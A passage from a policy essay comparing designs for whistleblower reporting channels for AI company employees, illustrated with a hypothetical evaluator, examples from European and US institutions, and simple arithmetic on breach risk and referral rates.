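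The evaluator calls the single body on Monday, and an adviser helps her decide what to report. On Tuesday a biologist reads her account and agrees that the published summary looks wrong. On Wednesday the body demands the raw scores from the company. On Thursday, if the law gives it the power, it orders the company to postpone the release. Only one office has learned her name, and nobody has had to wait for another agency to reply.

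Two months later, her manager moves her to another team. She wants the body to demand that the company give her old job back, which would confirm to the company that she had reported. But the body's investigators are quietly building a fraud case, and they don't want the company to know who their witness is. The head of the body has to choose between protecting the case and helping her. Keeping advisers out of investigations, as van Mil and Reijerman recommend, would not solve this, because the same person is in charge of both advisers and investigators. If a separate agency handled her retaliation claim, at least one official would have no reason to put the fraud case first.

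A single breach could also expose everybody who had ever reported. Suppose a body holds 100 names and has a 1% chance each year of a breach that reveals all of them. The expected number of people exposed is:

0.01 × 100 = 1 a year

If five offices hold 20 names each and face the same risk, the expected number is still one:

5 × 0.01 × 20 = 1 a year

At least one office would suffer a breach in about 5% of years instead of 1%, but each breach would reveal only 20 names. Concentrating the names therefore exposes no more of them on average, and may expose fewer if one well-funded body can afford stronger security. This assumes that thieves try equally hard in both cases, which seems doubtful. A database containing the secrets of every leading AI company, along with the names of the employees who revealed them, would be an unusually attractive target for a foreign government.

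A government can also take control of a single body or abolish it. Slovakia's government abolished the country's whistleblower office and set up its own organisation, though the Slovak Constitutional Court has provisionally blocked the replacement, according to Huis voor Klokkenluiders. The Dutch law tries to prevent such interference by barring the responsible minister from setting the House's policy or asking about individual cases, though the minister does nominate its board members. A government might only need to leave the body short of staff or to delay, as happened with the two US intelligence complaints.

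### One entrance that refers cases onward

An office that only receives and refers reports has no fraud case to protect and doesn't punish anyone, so it can make promises to the engineer that an enforcer can't. The evaluator only has to know one place to report. The office can keep her name to itself and send each other agency only the part of her report it needs.

One body can receive reports under several laws. National Law Review's *Treasury Department Unveils Website for Reporting Fraud and Money Laundering* (2026) describes a webpage that the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit opened in February 2026 to take confidential tips about fraud, money laundering and breaches of sanctions. All of those tips are used for enforcement, and the unit helps enforce the laws concerned. A single body for AI disclosures, by contrast, would have to handle more varied reports and rely on agencies it did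 not control.

When the evaluator calls this office on Monday, an intake officer divides her report. He sends one page about the test results, marked with Friday's date, to an agency with biologists. He sends the published summary to the attorney general, who can investigate whether the summary broke the law. Neither document includes her name, and both agencies have to send their questions through the intake officer. If her manager later moves her to another team, the officer can direct her to an employment lawyer and confirm that she reported in time.

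The engineer needs to understand the rules before he writes anything. If he describes his mistake in an ordinary report, the intake officer may send it to the attorney general before anyone tells him about the protected route for near misses. The first page of the website should ask what the person wants to happen and state plainly which reports the office has to pass on with the reporter's name, as NASA does with reports of crimes and accidents.

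The most likely failure is that a referral gets lost. The agency with the biologists might assume that the attorney general will stop the release, while the attorney general waits for the biologists' opinion, and the model would come out on Friday even though neither had refused to act. To prevent this, the office could make one agency responsible for each urgent report and require an answer within a day. It would also need staff who could take up a report if no agency accepted it, as Ireland's Commissioner can. These rules would have limits in the United States, because an office run by California could refer the evaluator's report to the SEC but could not order the SEC to answer.

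A careless referral could also reveal her identity. Each page may look harmless alone, but if one official asks the company about the second test run and another asks about the summary on the same day, her manager has two clues. The intake officer would have to coordinate their questions, and he may not have time to do that before Friday.

### Several entrances with common rules

Unlike the other designs, keeping several entrances means that no single official can stop a report. If the attorney general ignores her report, the evaluator can take it to another office without losing her legal protection. Governments can also use offices that already exist, each with its own powers and experts, and require all of them to protect names in the same way.

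The Netherlands works roughly like this, with the House as one of nine external authorities that can receive reports. The House set up a network in 2024 to help them interpret the law consistently, and their experts met four times in 2025. The nine authorities counted 183 reports for 2024, an average of about 20 each. Officials who see so few reports may have little practice at protecting a reporter's identity, and an office that took only reports about AI might see even fewer.

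The evaluator may also report to the wrong office. She could reasonably go to California's Office of Emergency Services because she thinks the release is an emergency, although SB 53 directs such warnings to the attorney general. The EU's whistleblower directive requires an authority that receives a report outside its remit to pass it securely to the right one within a reasonable time and tell the reporter that it has done so. An AI law could add that her legal protection starts on the day she first reports, whichever office she chose.

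How much the choice of entrance matters depends on how reliably the offices forward reports. Suppose 60% of people choose the right office, and each of the other reports has an 80% chance of reaching it eventually. The share that arrives is:

0.60 + (0.40 × 0.80) = 92%

A single entrance has to refer every report. If it does so successfully 95% of the time, it performs slightly better. But if the separate offices also forwarded reports 95% of the time, the share would rise to:

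0.60 + (0.40 × 0.95) = 98%

The separate offices would then do better because most reports would not need forwarding. These numbers are invented, though judging by the Dutch figures, 40% is a plausible share for people who pick the wrong office. The calculation also ignores delay. It counts a report that takes four days to reach the right office as a success, even though the report would arrive too late to affect Friday's release.

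A forwarding rule does not fix uneven security, because the evaluator may already have sent her results to the least secure office. The common rules could let every office accept a short description of the problem but allow only one or two to accept the results themselves.

Suppose the evaluator chooses the attorney general on Monday because her complaint is mainly about the misleading summary. The lawyers there understand the legal question immediately, but none of them can judge the test. Under the common rules, they send the technical question to another agency on Tuesday without giving her name. That agency may need until Thursday to find a biologist and obtain the scores. If it decides that the danger is real, it has a day to persuade somebody with the power to delay the release.

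An AI law could combine these designs. As in Ireland, it could create one office for people who don't know where to report and still protect those who go directly to another office. The evaluator would probably call that first office, since she has only five days and more than one kind of complaint. If she heard nothing by Wednesday, she could call the attorney general herself. The law could also fund independent lawyers to give confidential advice, so that she could ask about the results she e-mailed to herself before contacting any government office.
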